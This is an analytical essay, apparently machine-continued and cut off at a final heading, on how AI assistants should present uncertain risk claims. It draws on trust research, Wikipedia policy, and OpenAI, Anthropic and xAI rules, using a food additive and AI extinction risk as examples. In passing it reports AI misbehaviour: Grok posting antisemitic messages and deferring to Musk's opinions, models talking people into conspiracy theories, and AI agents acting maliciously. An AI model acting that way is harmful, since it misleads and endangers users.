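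Orchinik's results for lower percentages give a rough idea of how people react to weaker agreement. If the 0.24-point slope holds across the whole range, people who hear that 50% of experts accept a claim will believe it about 6 points less than people who hear 75%. But the participants had heard about climate change for years and knew that the percentages were hypothetical. People who have never heard of the additive may react more strongly, because they have little other information.

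How the assistant describes a lack of agreement also matters. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a research review, describes a study of a supposed link between aluminium and Alzheimer's disease. People found sources less credible when experts were evenly split over whether studies showed a link than when all the experts agreed that the matter was uncertain. The wider evidence is mixed. In another study, people were more trusting when outside researchers, rather than the scientists who did the work, pointed out the uncertainty. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles and found that reporting disagreement among experts made attitudes slightly less favourable (−0.12 standard deviations), while reporting gaps in knowledge made the information slightly more credible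 (0.09).

An assistant might try to seem credible by saying that "experts agree that the evidence is uncertain" when experts are divided, which would hide a disagreement the user may want to hear about.

Far fewer studies have examined consensus messages about AI. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which such messages raised support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness of it. The messages worked indirectly, by increasing how much agreement people perceived among scientists, which led to more favourable beliefs and more hope, and these raised support. The effect through beliefs was stronger when people thought scientists worked together poorly, and the effect through hope was stronger when they thought scientists worked together well.

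Neither experiment tested a warning about AI risk. A warning would presumably affect people by making them worried rather than hopeful, and the climate experiment found only a tiny effect on worry. The assistant would also need a real agreement to report, but AI researchers' estimates of the risk differ widely.

### When advice changes

New evidence will often overturn what an assistant said about a new risk. In *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes*, Gretton, Meyers and colleagues (2021) tested how people react when advice changes. They described real COVID-19 guidance by emphasising either how it had changed or how it had stayed the same. In their first experiment, with 300 people in Canada and the United States, reading about changes made participants rate both scientists and public health authorities as less expert.

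The second experiment had 1,399 American participants. Half first read a 98-word message explaining that better evidence can replace earlier findings, so authorities who follow the best science will sometimes change their advice. The table shows the average ratings (out of seven) of public health authorities.

| Rating | Forewarned? | Advice described as consistent | Advice described as changing |
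|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | No | 5.30 | 4.91 |
| Expertise | Yes | 5.01 | 5.09 |
| Trustworthiness | No | 5.17 | 4.80 |
| Trustworthiness | Yes | 4.98 | 5.08 |

The forewarning removed the penalty for changing advice but had a cost of its own. When the advice stayed the same, people who had read the forewarning rated the authorities as less expert. Whether a forewarning protects a reputation therefore depends on how likely the advice is to change. Let *q* be that probability. On trustworthiness, the forewarning gained 0.28 points when advice changed and lost 0.19 when it didn't, so it pays when

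$$0.28q > 0.19(1-q),$$

or when *q* is above about 40%. For expertise, the threshold is about 62%. These thresholds are rough, because the differences are small and some could be due to chance. The guidance in the experiment had also mostly moved towards more caution, and people may react differently when an adviser withdraws a warning.

*When evidence changes* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2024) tested a more specific kind of warning. Its 800 participants read a statement from an invented health authority that a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle. One version expressed no uncertainty, and one said the finding was uncertain without explaining why. The other two said it was uncertain either because few people had received the vaccine so far or because the authority's records of patients' outcomes were incomplete. All the participants then learned that new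 data showed a link. The authority lost less trust if it had admitted uncertainty beforehand, and giving a reason did no apparent harm. Dries calls the setup very artificial in an interview with Undark (*Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication*, 2024), and the participants were mostly young and well educated.

*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 328 British adults. Some heard an official say that a vaccine was "60% effective", and others heard "between 50% and 70%" with an explanation that the data allowed nothing more precise. The two groups trusted the official equally until they read that the best research put the figure near 40%. Trust then fell in both groups, but it fell 0.34 standard deviations further among those who had heard the single figure. Since 40%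 was outside the official's range too, people seem to have given the official credit for admitting uncertainty even though the estimate was wrong. The cautious version also used weaker language throughout, which may explain part of the difference.

*Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* reports that people trusted an automated adviser about equally whether or not it stated how uncertain it was, until it gave bad advice. After that, they trusted it significantly more if it had stated its uncertainty.

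Admitting uncertainty doesn't usually reduce trust. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect, and 23 of the studies individually found none. The average may hide differences between people, since *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) found that people's reactions depend on whether the evidence fits what they already believe. In two studies in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, a vague statement that a figure was uncertain made the information seem less trustworthy than a numerical range did.

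These results are another reason for the assistant to give a range instead of adding that "there is some uncertainty", and to say what would change its mind. A general reminder that science changes is more like Gretton's forewarning. It would be out of place in an answer about human-caused warming, where a reversal is very unlikely. In 2020, officials announced that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne" without such a warning, although their advice was much more likely to change.

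### Giving people the evidence

Evidence can change beliefs much more than reports of expert agreement do. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory to explain why. GPT-4 Turbo then discussed the theory with each person and gave evidence against the reasons they had given. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

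The dialogues had effects of between 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, around ten times as large as the effect of the 97% message on climate beliefs. This comparison overstates the dialogues' advantage, because every participant started out believing a theory, which left plenty of room for their beliefs to change. A conversation about one person's reasons is also a much stronger treatment than a single sentence.

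In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 2,193 Americans to find out what makes the dialogues work, changing one feature at a time. The dialogues still worked when the researchers told participants that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, or cut the AI's replies to half their length. A single tailored message also worked in place of a conversation. The effect weakened substantially only when the researchers told the AI to persuade people without facts or arguments. Even then, the AI said that the theory was false.

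One version told the AI to inform people instead of persuading them, and it worked about as well as the original. That is encouraging for a separate-reporting policy. But only 127 people received that version, and the researchers had planned for enough participants to detect a halving of the effect, so they could have missed a smaller loss.

Who is speaking matters less than one might expect. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the dialogues worked even when people thought they were talking to a human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concludes that chatbots succeed despite people knowing they are AI. Still, people don't judge arguments entirely on their merits. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found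 that people who had reason to think a model was politically biased were less persuaded by it, by 0.31 standard deviations in the stronger of two treatments.

### Persuading people and informing them

These dialogues mostly concerned theories that the evidence clearly contradicts, so reducing belief usually made people more accurate. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that models could use the same method to talk people into conspiracy theories, and that people are not inherently better at resisting an AI that misleads them than one that tells them the truth. However, arguing against the theories led to large changes of mind more often, and a later correction could reverse the increase in belief. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theories, and GPT-5.2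 almost always refused to promote them.

A model can also mislead with accurate facts if it picks only those on one side, which is a particular problem for new claims. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested dialogues with a language model soon after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. According to an earlier version of the paper, the first experiment had 789 participants, and those with conspiratorial views exchanged five rounds of messages with the model. The dialogues reduced belief in conspiracy theories, although almost nothing was publicly known about Trump's attacker or his motives at the time.

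With so few facts available, the model presumably had to rely on general reasons for doubt, such as the lack of evidence for a plot. Those are good reasons, since most such theories are false, but an assistant could have used them in 1907 to talk a textile worker out of worrying about asbestos. The researchers decided in advance which side the model should argue, and nobody can do that for a new risk without first judging whether it is real.

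A test of how well advice informs people would therefore need to include true claims as well as false ones. Suppose users ask about 100 alarming claims, ten of them true, and initially give each a 40% chance of being true. One adviser talks down every claim, while another explains the evidence for and against each. The last column gives the average squared difference between the probability users assign to a claim and the truth (1 if true, 0 if false), so lower is better. All the figures are invented.

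| | Belief in the 10 true claims | Belief in the 90 false claims | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any advice | 40% | 40% | 0.18 |
| After talking every claim down | 20% | 20% | 0.10 |
| After explaining the evidence | 60% | 15% | 0.04 |

The first adviser makes users more accurate on average but less accurate about each of the ten real dangers. An experiment that used only false claims would show little difference between the two advisers, because belief in those claims would fall to 20% with one and 15% with the other.

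Good information can also be less persuasive. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* reports that telling people how uncertain the evidence was made them less likely to say that they would wear glasses to protect themselves against COVID-19. That is a reasonable response to weak evidence, even if a campaign for eye protection would count it as a failure. An adviser also does not have to be one-sided to keep people's trust. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared persuasive messages about COVID-19 vaccines with balanced ones that gave risks, benefits and uncertainties, and reports that the balanced messages did not undermine trust.

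It is harder to tell persuading from informing when nobody knows the right answer. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event about whether AI could cause human extinction. Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

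Before and after the event, participants estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose from about 50% to 57%.

| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
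|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The audience had chosen to attend and was already unusually worried. About half of the roughly 180 attendees didn't complete both surveys, and the study had no control group. Some respondents may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although their answers were anonymous.

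Before the event, familiarity made no significant difference to people's estimates, but afterwards those who had known least gave higher ones. If the pattern arose because newcomers learned arguments that the experts already knew, their estimates should have moved closer to the experts' instead. This is weak evidence at most, because only ten people described themselves as experts, and two of them changed their answers.

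People with little prior familiarity also gained the most confidence, 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take the link between higher estimates and higher confidence as a sign that people had updated their beliefs, but a one-sided talk could produce the same link. The survey could have tested understanding directly by asking people to explain one of Kestin's counterarguments, such as that models trained on human writing may be better able to understand human values.

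## What Wikipedia and AI developers instruct

Whether an assistant informs its users or tries to persuade them depends partly on what its developer tells it to do. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have published their instructions, and the US government has set conditions for the models it buys. Wikipedia's volunteer editors worked out rules for a similar problem about two decades earlier, and some of OpenAI's wording closely resembles theirs. All of these rules are hard to apply to the food additive because nobody has yet reviewed the preprint.

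### Wikipedia's three rules

Wikipedia's *due weight* rule requires editors to cover the significant views found in reliable sources, in proportion to how prominent each view is in those sources. The beliefs of the public and of editors don't count. Co-founder Jimmy Wales said in 2003 that editors should be able to support a majority view from standard reference works and name prominent supporters of a significant minority view. He added that a view held by only a tiny minority doesn't belong in the encyclopedia, even if it is true and an editor can prove it.

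Under Wikipedia's ban on *original research*, editors can't add facts or conclusions that no reliable source has published, including conclusions they reach by combining sources. If one source says an additive damages kidneys and another says a brand of soup contains it, an editor can't write that the soup damages kidneys. Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales has said the ban began as a practical way to deal with people who wanted to promote their own theories of physics.

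Editors also prefer secondary sources to primary ones, and they are strictest about this in medicine. Wikipedia's medical guideline recommends systematic reviews, textbooks and statements by major medical bodies, and says editors should generally avoid single studies and news reports about them. It allows exceptions, such as a large trial with a surprising result, if the article makes clear that the finding comes from one study.

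Under these rules, Wikipedia's article on the additive would leave out the preprint. It would also leave out the objection that salty food could explain the result, unless someone had published that objection. Readers would find only what regulators had concluded before the preprint appeared, much as if Wikipedia had a policy of deferring to experts.

These rules make sense for an encyclopedia written by strangers. Most editors use pseudonyms, so nobody can tell whether an editor who calls the preprint sound is a kidney specialist or works for a rival manufacturer. Editors could argue for months about the study's methods, but they can quickly check whether a review has discussed it. An encyclopedia also doesn't have to report new findings first, so leaving one out for a year does less harm than it would in a public health bulletin.

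Some of those reasons also apply to an assistant. Users can't check its expertise any more easily than readers can check an anonymous editor's, so it should link to its sources. But an assistant doesn't have to settle disputes between editors, and it is usually answering someone who has already heard about the preprint. If it doesn't mention the preprint, that person may think it looked and found nothing. An assistant can also write "I think", which an encyclopedia article can't, so it can add its own inferences without presenting them as published knowledge.

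When an editor adds a bad inference to a Wikipedia article, other editors can remove it, and later readers see the corrected version. An assistant lacks this protection because a bad inference in a private conversation usually has only one reader. This is a reason for the assistant to show the steps behind its inferences, but it doesn't justify banning inferences.

The due weight rule also has a drawback that Wales openly accepted. In 1906 Montague Murray was one of very few doctors who had described lung disease from asbestos, and an encyclopedia following this rule might have left out his patient's case. That delay is acceptable for Wikipedia because people can look elsewhere for early warnings, but a worker who asks an AI assistant about the dust may not look anywhere else.

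### False balance

Due weight protects readers against *false balance*, which means giving two views similar treatment when the evidence or the experts strongly favour one. Research on the subject usually starts from *Balance as Bias* (2004), for which Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff sampled 636 articles about global warming published in four leading US newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% of the articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to the warming and the view that natural changes alone explain it. Another 35% presented both views but emphasised the human contribution. By following the professional norm of quoting both sides, reporters misrepresented what most climate scientists thought.

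An assistant with a neutral-listing policy can easily make the same mistake. The sentence "Some toxicologists think the additive harms kidneys, and others think it doesn't" is true whether the field has a single dissenter or is evenly split, and a user can't tell which. This is the main way neutral listing fails, and describing each side's arguments in more detail doesn't fix it.

Defenders of balance can reply that experts are sometimes divided. Physicists don't agree on what causes high-temperature superconductivity, so an accurate answer lists the competing explanations, and an assistant that gave only one would falsely imply a consensus. Balanced newspaper articles about climate change were also easier to defend in 1990 than in 2001. In 1990 the UN's climate panel thought it would take a decade or more before observations could show unequivocally that the greenhouse effect was getting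 stronger. By 2001 it had concluded that greenhouse gases had probably caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. Even in 1990, though, scientists were mainly unsure how much warming had already occurred and how fast it would continue, and few thought that natural changes explained everything.

The additive fits neither pattern because almost nobody has studied it, and the assistant has to say so. Putting "some researchers report a link" beside "the food agency knows of no evidence of harm" suggests that both camps have examined the question, when perhaps only one has. Weighting the two views by their support wouldn't help either, because there is hardly any expert opinion to measure.

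### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec. The current version, announced on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, groups the rules under five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared it with the older text in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the two similar in both philosophy and practice. The detailed wording of the October 2025 version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), is therefore still a fair guide to how the company wants its models to handle evidence.

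That version says the model should rely on reliable sources for factual questions and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. For moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the considerations without taking a stance. If a topic has several viewpoints, the model should give the strongest arguments for each significant one and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". If there is no valid opposing view, it should answer plainly and avoid "false neutrality".

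OpenAI's rule about attention is almost the same as Wikipedia's due weight, except that it considers evidential support as well as acceptance. Acceptance and evidence agree on human-caused warming. They would have conflicted on stomach ulcers in the early 1980s, when most specialists accepted the acid theory but neglected evidence favoured bacteria. OpenAI doesn't explain which should take priority in such a case. Acceptance gives no guidance on the additive, so the model has only the evidence to go by.

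Whether the additive damages kidneys is a factual question, so the model should lean towards the better-supported answer. But once newspapers treat the matter as a controversy, the model might too, and then the advice in the October 2025 text is odd. In one of its examples, a user insists that the model pick a side in an unnamed debate, and the model may reply by flipping an imaginary coin. That is harmless when the model has no view to offer, but here the coin would land on "harmful" half the time, although the evidence supports a probability of about one in eight.

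OpenAI also wants the model to express uncertainty whenever that would or should affect what the user does, and to be more explicit about it when a mistake could cause serious harm. It ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

A ranking alone doesn't determine when to hedge. Let the four kinds of answer be worth *a* (confident and right), *b* (hedged and right), −*c* (hedged and wrong) and −*d* (confident and wrong), and let *p* be the chance that the answer is right. Speaking confidently is better than hedging when

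$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{d-c}{a-b}.$$

The answer "this additive doesn't harm kidneys" has about an 88% chance of being right, or odds of roughly 7 to 1. Suppose a confident right answer is worth 2, a hedged right answer 1, a hedged wrong answer −1 and a confident wrong answer −4. The model should then sound confident, because the odds are better than the 3 to 1 it needs. If a confident wrong answer is worth −10 instead, the model needs odds better than 9 to 1, so it should hedge. Both sets of values fit OpenAI's ranking, but its advice about serious harm favours the second, which seems right for a possible poison.

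The ranking also works poorly for probabilities. If the model's answer gives a one in eight chance of harm and the additive turns out to be harmful, that answer would presumably rank as hedged and wrong, even though such estimates can only be judged over many cases.

OpenAI tells its model to avoid percentages unless someone asks for numbers, and to use phrases such as "I think" or "it might be", so the model wouldn't normally give a figure such as "one in eight". This rule conflicts with the two studies in which people trusted a numerical range more than a vague statement of uncertainty. But in the tests on biological hypotheses, even the strongest models gave badly calibrated probabilities, so for now the rule may protect users from some false precision. A developer that had checked its model's estimates against later findings would have less reason to keep the rule.

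For medical questions, the October 2025 text adds that the model should inform people without giving definitive advice that is better left to a licensed professional. Its example is a user who gets dizzy on standing up. The model may explain that a drop in blood pressure typically causes this and say when to see a doctor, but it may not simply announce a diagnosis. The model could similarly tell someone who asks about the additive that cutting down has little downside and that people with kidney disease should ask their doctor.

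Users and the companies building on the model can change its default of objectivity, but only by saying so. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model shouldn't treat its guess about what people would like to hear as a request for a slanted answer. A user who sounds terrified of additives should therefore get the same facts as one who thinks food scares are nonsense. The model can still take a side when asked, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

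The drawback of this freedom is that users may not know what a company has told the model to say. In an example from October 2025, a company instructs the model to oppose affirmative action, and the model does so. A food manufacturer could presumably have its customer service bot defend the additive in the same way, unless this counted as deception under OpenAI's usage policies. OpenAI promises never to use system messages in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity on purpose, but users will find this hardest to check when they ask about OpenAI itself.

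Two newer passages also apply to early warnings. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention an update of 18 August that clarified how models should treat false or unsupported premises. A user who asks, "Since this additive wrecks kidneys, what should I eat instead?" relies on an unsupported premise, and a good answer would suggest alternatives and mention that the claim rests on a single study. Mowshowitz quotes a passage from the October 2026 text that instructs the model to consider how users might respond to relevant information or consequences they have overlooked, while leaving the decision to them. If someone with kidney disease asks for a week of recipes that contain the additive, this instruction seems to favour mentioning the preprint.

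Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to show the model what to do in difficult cases. The older text similarly illustrates factual questions with "Is the Earth flat?", which gives little guidance on how to present a claim from a three-week-old preprint.

Good rules also don't guarantee good answers. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) released tests of how well models follow the Spec, and OpenAI believes the results show broad improvement over time. But the tests are designed to cover as many rules as possible with a small number of examples, so a high overall score is weak evidence of how well a model handles a new health scare.

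### Claude's constitution

Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026. According to Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026), the company uses the document to create training examples and to rank Claude's responses. The constitution relies more on explaining reasons than on fixed rules. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character with OpenAI's rules of action and thinks the October 2026 Spec widened the difference.

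Anthropic gives Claude more explicit permission to contradict officials than OpenAI gives its models. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning even when this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies", and to be willing to disagree with experts when it has good reason. If Claude thinks the food agency never read the preprint, it should say so and not treat "no evidence of harm" as settling the matter.

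In the same document, Anthropic asks Claude to be wary of actively promoting its own views, to offer balanced perspectives where relevant, and to encourage people to think for themselves. Anthropic asks this because it worries about Claude making people's opinions more alike.

These two requests conflict when Claude has reached a view that most people don't share. Suppose it puts the risk from the additive at one in eight. Calibration is a reason to give that estimate, because "the agency knows of no evidence" would leave many users too confident that the additive is safe. But 200,000 people might adopt the figure without looking at the study, so the worry about influence is a reason to withhold it.

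Askell and colleagues partly resolve this by giving different guidance for different subjects. They want Claude to be reticent by default about hot-button issues, mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, they want Claude to say so plainly, and they add that reticence doesn't excuse false balance. This approach works well for human-caused warming, where the evidence is clear, and for abortion, where values differ. The additive falls in between. Its evidence is ambiguous, but few people have strong feelings about it yet, so Claude could reasonably give its view.

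However, public feeling can change faster than evidence, so ambiguous evidence is a better reason for an assistant to be reticent than a heated dispute. In March 2020, whether to wear a mask in a shop was mostly a practical question in many Western countries, but within months it became a political one in the United States. An assistant that became more reticent as the dispute intensified would have held back its judgment just when more people were asking for it.

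The worry about uniform opinion favours describing the evidence and giving reasons, because users who know that the whole case rests on one dietary study can disagree with Claude's figure. It doesn't favour deference, because if Claude repeats the agency's sentence to 200,000 people, they all hear the same thing. Separate reporting therefore satisfies more of the constitution than deference or a bare verdict would.

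### Grok's instructions and the US order

xAI's published rules for its assistant Grok are much shorter, because they are lines in a system prompt. The company began publishing Grok's prompts in May 2025, after an unauthorised change had made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. One of those prompts told Grok to be extremely sceptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media.

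In early July 2025 xAI added instructions for Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated. Within days Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, some of them praising Hitler, and xAI removed the instruction about politically incorrect claims. The company later mainly blamed older instructions that a code change had reactivated, including one about not being afraid to offend people, so the removed instruction may not have been the main cause. Later that month xAI told Grok to base its answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Elon Musk or the company, because Grok 4 had been looking up Musk's opinions before giving its own.

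"Assume the media are biased" is too general a rule for judging evidence. A newspaper that would print any food scare adds nothing to the preprint, and Grok would be right to ignore its alarm. But a newspaper that asked three toxicologists to read the study has added useful evidence. Suspicion of authority doesn't help much with the additive either, because the agency may have made its statement without considering the study, and an assistant can check that without assuming bias.

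"Well substantiated" is a sensible standard, but it needs a threshold. One unreviewed study may be enough to substantiate the claim that the additive carries some risk, but not the claim that it damages kidneys. An assistant that doesn't distinguish the two claims could treat an alarming headline as well substantiated and repeat it.

President Donald Trump signed an executive order on 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which covers language models that federal agencies buy. Its truth-seeking principle requires these models to be truthful, to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". A second principle requires ideological neutrality. The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 on putting both principles into contracts, and gave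 agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The order doesn't regulate what assistants tell the general public, although a company may prefer to train one model for all its customers.

Information about the additive is incomplete, so a model in a government office that answered only "there is no evidence of harm" would arguably violate the truth-seeking principle, even if it was quoting a government agency. A seller might still think it safer to repeat official positions than to contradict its customer. The order doesn't specify whether an official position counts as reliable information when the officials haven't examined the evidence.

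### Claims that nobody has reviewed

Most of these rules work best once someone has written a review. The next table shows how each one applies to the additive before a review exists.

| Rules | What they most plausibly require | What they leave undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Leave the preprint out until a secondary source assesses it | When one study is important enough to be an exception |
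| OpenAI | Describe the study and the agency's position, and express doubt in words | How much attention a claim deserves when few experts have accepted or rejected it |
| Anthropic | Give a calibrated view, even if it differs from the agency's | Whether to volunteer that view or wait until someone asks |
| xAI, July 2025 | Judge the study directly and distrust media opinion about it | How much evidence makes a claim "well substantiated" |
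| US order | Acknowledge that the information is incomplete | Whether an unreviewed preprint counts as reliable information |

An editor could apply Wikipedia's rule without judging the study. This makes it suitable for a site edited by strangers, but also the least useful of these answers to someone who has just read the headline. The others all require the assistant to judge how good the evidence is, and none includes a method for doing so.

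A developer could fill this gap with a rule requiring separate reporting whenever no review exists. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules don't seem to forbid this, as long as OpenAI's models use words instead of percentages.

Such a rule would need a limit, because anyone can post a preprint, including a manufacturer that wants its additive to look safe or a competitor that wants it to look dangerous. If the assistant brought up every new study, the people Wikipedia's ban on original research was meant to keep out could easily reach the assistant's users. The assistant could discuss any study a user asks about, but volunteer one only when the expected harm is large enough to justify a warning.

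## Claims about AI risk

Whether AI could kill everyone is a harder question for an assistant than whether a food additive damages kidneys. Although thousands of experts have opinions about AI and hardly any have studied the additive, the AI experts disagree widely, and it is unclear which of them to ask. Official positions conflict, and new evidence appears every month. The company that built the assistant also has a stake in the answer, because it sells AI.

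### Who counts as an expert

AI researchers know how the systems work, but most of them work on improving them, and few have studied how a civilisation could end. The question also extends into other fields. It depends on whether developers will build systems far more capable than people, whether those systems would turn against people or help someone who wanted to harm them, and whether they could kill people faster than anyone could respond. AI researchers know the most about the first part, and specialists in disease and weapons know the most about the last. Lewis's example of the atomic bomb raised the same difficulty.

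In Scientific American, a scientist at RAND, an American research organisation that studies national security, describes a project that began with the hypothesis that no scenario exists in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", because humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. The project assesses the risk directly, using knowledge of weapons that most AI researchers lack. But a team that finds no certain route to extinction hasn't shown that the chance is below 5%. Being dispersed also protects people less well against a permanent loss of power than against extinction, and many surveys count the two together.

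Governments have no agreed answer for an assistant to repeat either. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, 28 countries and the European Union warned that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. In September 2026, the Guardian reported that the US vice-president, JD Vance, had dismissed AI regulation. A government can believe in a risk and still oppose regulating it, so an assistant that quotes either position should say whether it concerns the risk or the regulation.

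### What researchers and forecasters estimate

The best-known figures come from a 2023 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026) analysed the 1,321 answers in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. The median was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

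A few high answers can raise the mean far above the median. Suppose ten researchers answer 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 70%. The median is 5% and the mean is 16.4%, similar to the figures in the real survey. Without the two highest answers, the mean would be 5.5%.

An assistant that defers to these researchers therefore has to choose between repeating the median and the mean. The median describes a typical researcher. The mean is the better choice for someone who thinks each researcher is equally likely to be the one with the right probability. Both are reasonable, but one is more than three times the other. The answers are also too scattered to count as a consensus of probabilities in Dellsén's sense, and are further apart than even the private estimates of the 1976 swine flu advisers.

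Kauk cites a 2023 forecasting tournament in which the estimates of specialists and *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records of predicting events, differed by roughly a factor of ten. If specialists put a risk at 5% and superforecasters at 0.5%, weighting the groups equally gives 2.75%. Superforecasters earned their better records on questions that resolved within months or a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting extinctions.

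*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports a newer survey, in which researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts to estimate the chance of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if AI companies carry on as they are. The estimates were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21% for cyberattacks and weapons, and 12.8% for false information, the lowest in the chart. An assistant shouldn't present this as a rise from 5% to 21.5%, because a catastrophe can fall far short of extinction and the 2023 question had no deadline.

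Small panels are even less informative. For The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, editors asked five experts, and three said no. If the field were evenly split, at least three of five randomly chosen experts would say no half the time. Even if 70% of the field would say yes, this would happen about one time in six. A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show how likely an expert thinks the risk is, since someone who puts it at 5% could honestly give either answer.

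Estimates from prominent individuals vary even more. Scribner reports 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% from Elon Musk, and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, considers the danger much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some of these people mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, has said 10% to 20%, but told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

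### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, then gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Amodei followed days later with an essay calling for laboratories and governments to cooperate on pacing AI development. Amodei also warned that AI could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

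In ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the scenarios "sci-fi" and said they tempt the leading labs because they help with recruitment. Franzen worries less about AI wiping out humanity than about people using AI to oppress and kill one another.

The sceptics can point to gaps in the case that AI could cause human extinction. Coxon admitted that it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios. In a report described by ABC News, RAND concluded that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because the systems that control them have strict safeguards. RAND added that this could change if militaries built AI into their decisions or if AI gained unauthorised access. It also said that AI could transform the design of new pathogens, but in its scenario people would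 still plan and carry out the attack.

Much of the disagreement arises because the claims cover different periods. Scribner cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a group of experts, which found that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. This finding is compatible with Hubinger's estimate, which covers ten years. An assistant that used the finding to answer a question about the future would reassure people without justification. The finding can also go out of date quickly. By September, Scribner could point to recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously, although none came close to endangering humanity.

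A resignation is also weaker evidence than the headlines suggested. AI companies employ thousands of people whose opinions vary, so one of the most worried may leave whether or not the danger is real. Suppose an alarmed resignation was 90% likely if AI will cause a catastrophe and 60% likely if it won't. News of it should then raise a 5% estimate of the chance of catastrophe to only about 7%. Coxon's arguments could deserve more weight, but an assistant has to assess them separately from the fact that a well-placed person believes them.

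Questioning motives has the same limitation. If doom scenarios help companies to recruit, companies have a reason to repeat them whether or not they are true. Their repetition is then weak evidence for the scenarios, but the motive is also a weak argument that the scenarios are false. Recruitment is also a poor explanation for Coxon, who gave up a job.

The date in Amodei's warning gives it one advantage over the others. But "could potentially" makes the warning hard to check, because if nobody has taken over the internet by September 2027, Amodei can still say that it was possible. An assistant reporting the warning should keep the word "could" so that it doesn't present the warning as a forecast.

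### What models answer

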